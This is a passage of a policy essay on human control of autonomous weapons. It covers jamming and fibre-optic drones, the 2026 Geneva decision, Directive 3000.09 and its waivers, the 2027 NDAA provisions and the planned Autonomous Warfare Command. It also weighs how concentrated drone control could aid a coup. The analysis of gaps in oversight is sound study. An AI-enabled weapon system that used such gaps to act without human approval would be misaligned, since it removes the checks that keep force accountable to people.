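Radio jamming explains much of the interest in such weapons. The pilot of an ordinary small attack drone watches its camera picture and steers it by radio. A jammer floods those frequencies with noise, so the picture breaks up and the drone stops responding, often in the last few hundred metres before it hits. Engineers have answered this in several ways:

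- They can connect the drone to its pilot by a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds in flight and which radio noise cannot affect. The pilot keeps full control, but the cable limits range and can snag or break.
- They can add software that keeps the drone on course for a target the pilot has already picked. A person still chooses what to attack, but may not be able to call the attack off.
- They can let the drone find and choose a target by itself within an area or category that its operators set beforehand.

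Jamming therefore encourages armies to remove the operator but does not force them to. Russia and Ukraine have both used fibre-optic drones in large numbers. But the step from the second method to the third is worrying because it can be mainly a change of software. An army could take it as gradually as the RAF moved from bombing oil plants to bombing city centres.

Russia's jamming of Ukrainian pilots' radios is the clearest rival pressure among the current cases. It works differently from the pressure in the repeated game, because it made the pilots less useful without Russia having to drop an approval rule of its own. Some of Schneider's fictional cabinets loosened their control of nuclear weapons for much the same reason. Ukraine also had other reasons to reduce operator control, including a shortage of soldiers and manufacturers keen to try new products. Neither country had a treaty obligation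 to keep an operator in control, so the two incidents are better evidence of the temptation to give up that control than of a rule collapsing.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that jamming reduces human control to "an illusion". An operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot see what it attacks, and courts may find no intention behind a particular death because the operator chose a category of target rather than a specific person. Other lawyers reply that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible for the result and for the precautions taken beforehand.

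The timing of lost contact matters a good deal for an approval rule. Jamming interrupts supervision after launch, but several people in a command post can still agree on the launch before a swarm takes off. They would have less information than a pilot, and they could not have known who would be sheltering near the petrol station. Still, the decision to launch is the important one for preventing deliberate misuse.

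### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussions at the United Nations in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, a report published that month in The Science Diplomat, says that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia also resisted binding rules.

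The states with the most to gain from autonomous weapons were thus among those that wanted the weakest commitment, much as the naval powers refused to give up submarines in 1922. Pressure from rivals is a plausible reason. Another is that these states simply wanted freedom of action, as American officials did when they ended Britain's veto over the atomic bomb.

The talks also proceed by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text. The experts' latest draft before the decision dealt with human control before and during a weapon's use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the draft does not cover a jammed drone operating where nobody can observe it, and that it assigns no responsibility to the companies that build such systems.

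### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09. The department revised the directive in January 2023. The directive's central requirement is that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

The directive requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). A person therefore does not have to approve each attack. The directive does not specify what level of judgment is appropriate. In principle, a weapon like the one used near Bakhmut could satisfy the directive if the reviewers were convinced that commanders understood where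 and against whom they were launching it.

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. But these officials all serve under the same president, and they approve a type of weapon rather than each order to use it. Once the weapon is in service, their approval would not stop a commander or a president from using it on a new target.

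Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review if there is an "urgent military need". In a war with a strong rival, almost every promising weapon might seem urgent, so rival pressure would probably weaken the review through this exception first. The waiver resembles the emergency clause that lets Chinese commanders act before their party committee meets.

Congress has responded by requiring the department to report to it. A law for 2024 requires the department to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. A law for 2025 added yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 defence act requires written notice of each waiver, with reasons, within 30 days. These provisions let legislators learn of a waiver after it takes effect but do not let them block it. According to Lawfare,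 the 2026 act also gives them some insight into the department's legal analysis.

Meanwhile the department's leaders have pressed for speed. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Competition with China is part of the background, but an administration that valued speed for its own sake, or wanted to shake up a slow bureaucracy, might have written the same sentences. The directive stayed in force, and reviewers can still withhold approval, though they now know that their superior opposes delay.

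### The Senate's text and what happened to it

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the directive's requirements into law through its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. The draft, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and made it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would need a way to return to manual control, and the military would have to keep records of how targets were selected and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also prohibited the use of AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

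A log made by the weapon would be harder to falsify than the reports in Lavelle's command were, provided that someone outside the unit could read it and nobody inside could edit it. The committee assigned the testing of these weapons to an office whose budget the Pentagon had just proposed cutting by two-thirds. If that cut were made, an official who relies on the office's findings could still have the power of approval but much less information on which to base a decision.

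Part of the text came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that left considerable room for exceptions. The version published by GovInfo requires systems to allow supervision and intervention "to the maximum extent practicable" and when "appropriate given system design". The same passage calls for mechanisms to enable manual control when a system is jammed. A drone cannot receive manual commands over a jammed radio link, so this could mean a backup link, or software that makes the drone abandon its attack. A department short of time might decide that neither was practicable.

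The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Most of its language followed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that names "maximizing autonomy" among its purposes. The Republican majority accepted this text from two Democrats. Some senators evidently thought the military could adopt autonomy quickly and still accept legal limits on it.

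The push for limits came largely from domestic politics. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links it to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began in February over contract terms for the company's models. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both chambers' defence bills as attempts to check the Pentagon after arguments over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) mentions the rapid growth of military AI in that war. Legislators therefore tried to tighten an approval rule during war and competition, which a simple theory of rival pressure would not predict.

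But Congress had still not enacted a final version of the bill at the start of December. On 14 July, a Senate motion to begin debate on the whole bill got 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill covered everything from soldiers' pay to shipbuilding, so the vote is poor evidence that senators rejected the rules on autonomy. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a bill that the full House had passed with one that had only got through the Senate committee.

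Three members of the House offered a different rule in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that their bill would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight without approval would be enough. For five years, commanders would also have to check any AI-generated target against a source that did not use AI. This independent check would have addressed the problem that Abraham's officers described. Missile defence, where minutes matter most, would be exempt.

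None of these rules, in the United States, Israel or Geneva, yet requires several independent people to approve automated force. The American bills mostly require only one human somewhere in the process. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines its central term by the ability of "a human". Such a rule could help prevent accidents and make it easier to punish someone for a crime, but it would not hinder a leader who had one loyal officer to supply the judgment.

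Bloomberg Law reports that the Senate text would have banned using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. This ban comes closer to addressing Forethought's concern about coups than anything in Directive 3000.09. But it did not provide for independent approvers, so it would have relied on officials to refuse an illegal order or on courts to act in time.

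### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that a new Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The stated reason was that the purchasing system was too slow to keep up with technological change (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Hegseth compared cheap drones to the English longbows that defeated French knights at Agincourt in 1415. That comparison is about rivals, but complaints about slow purchasing are also common in peacetime.

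Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memorandum of 30 November set the timetable for the command. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is due to begin operating by 1 October. Its approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces cheaply and in large numbers. The mission statement does not cover who may order an attack.

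Putting so many drones under one headquarters goes against a Forethought suggestion to divide autonomous weapons among many officers. How much this concentrates power depends on who would command the drones in battle. The Senate committee had proposed a similar command that would prepare the forces and employ them through other commands, leaving several generals between the president and the weapons. Hegseth wants "service-like authorities" for his version, meaning powers like those of the army or navy to buy equipment and develop a workforce. Those powers alone would not put every drone under one officer's orders.

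A new command of this kind needs a law, but according to the memorandum, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass one. The proposed approval rules have no such fallback. If the 2027 bill passes without them, Hegseth can still assemble part of the command, and the main rule on human judgment will remain a directive that his department can rewrite, as long as it briefs Congress within 30 days.
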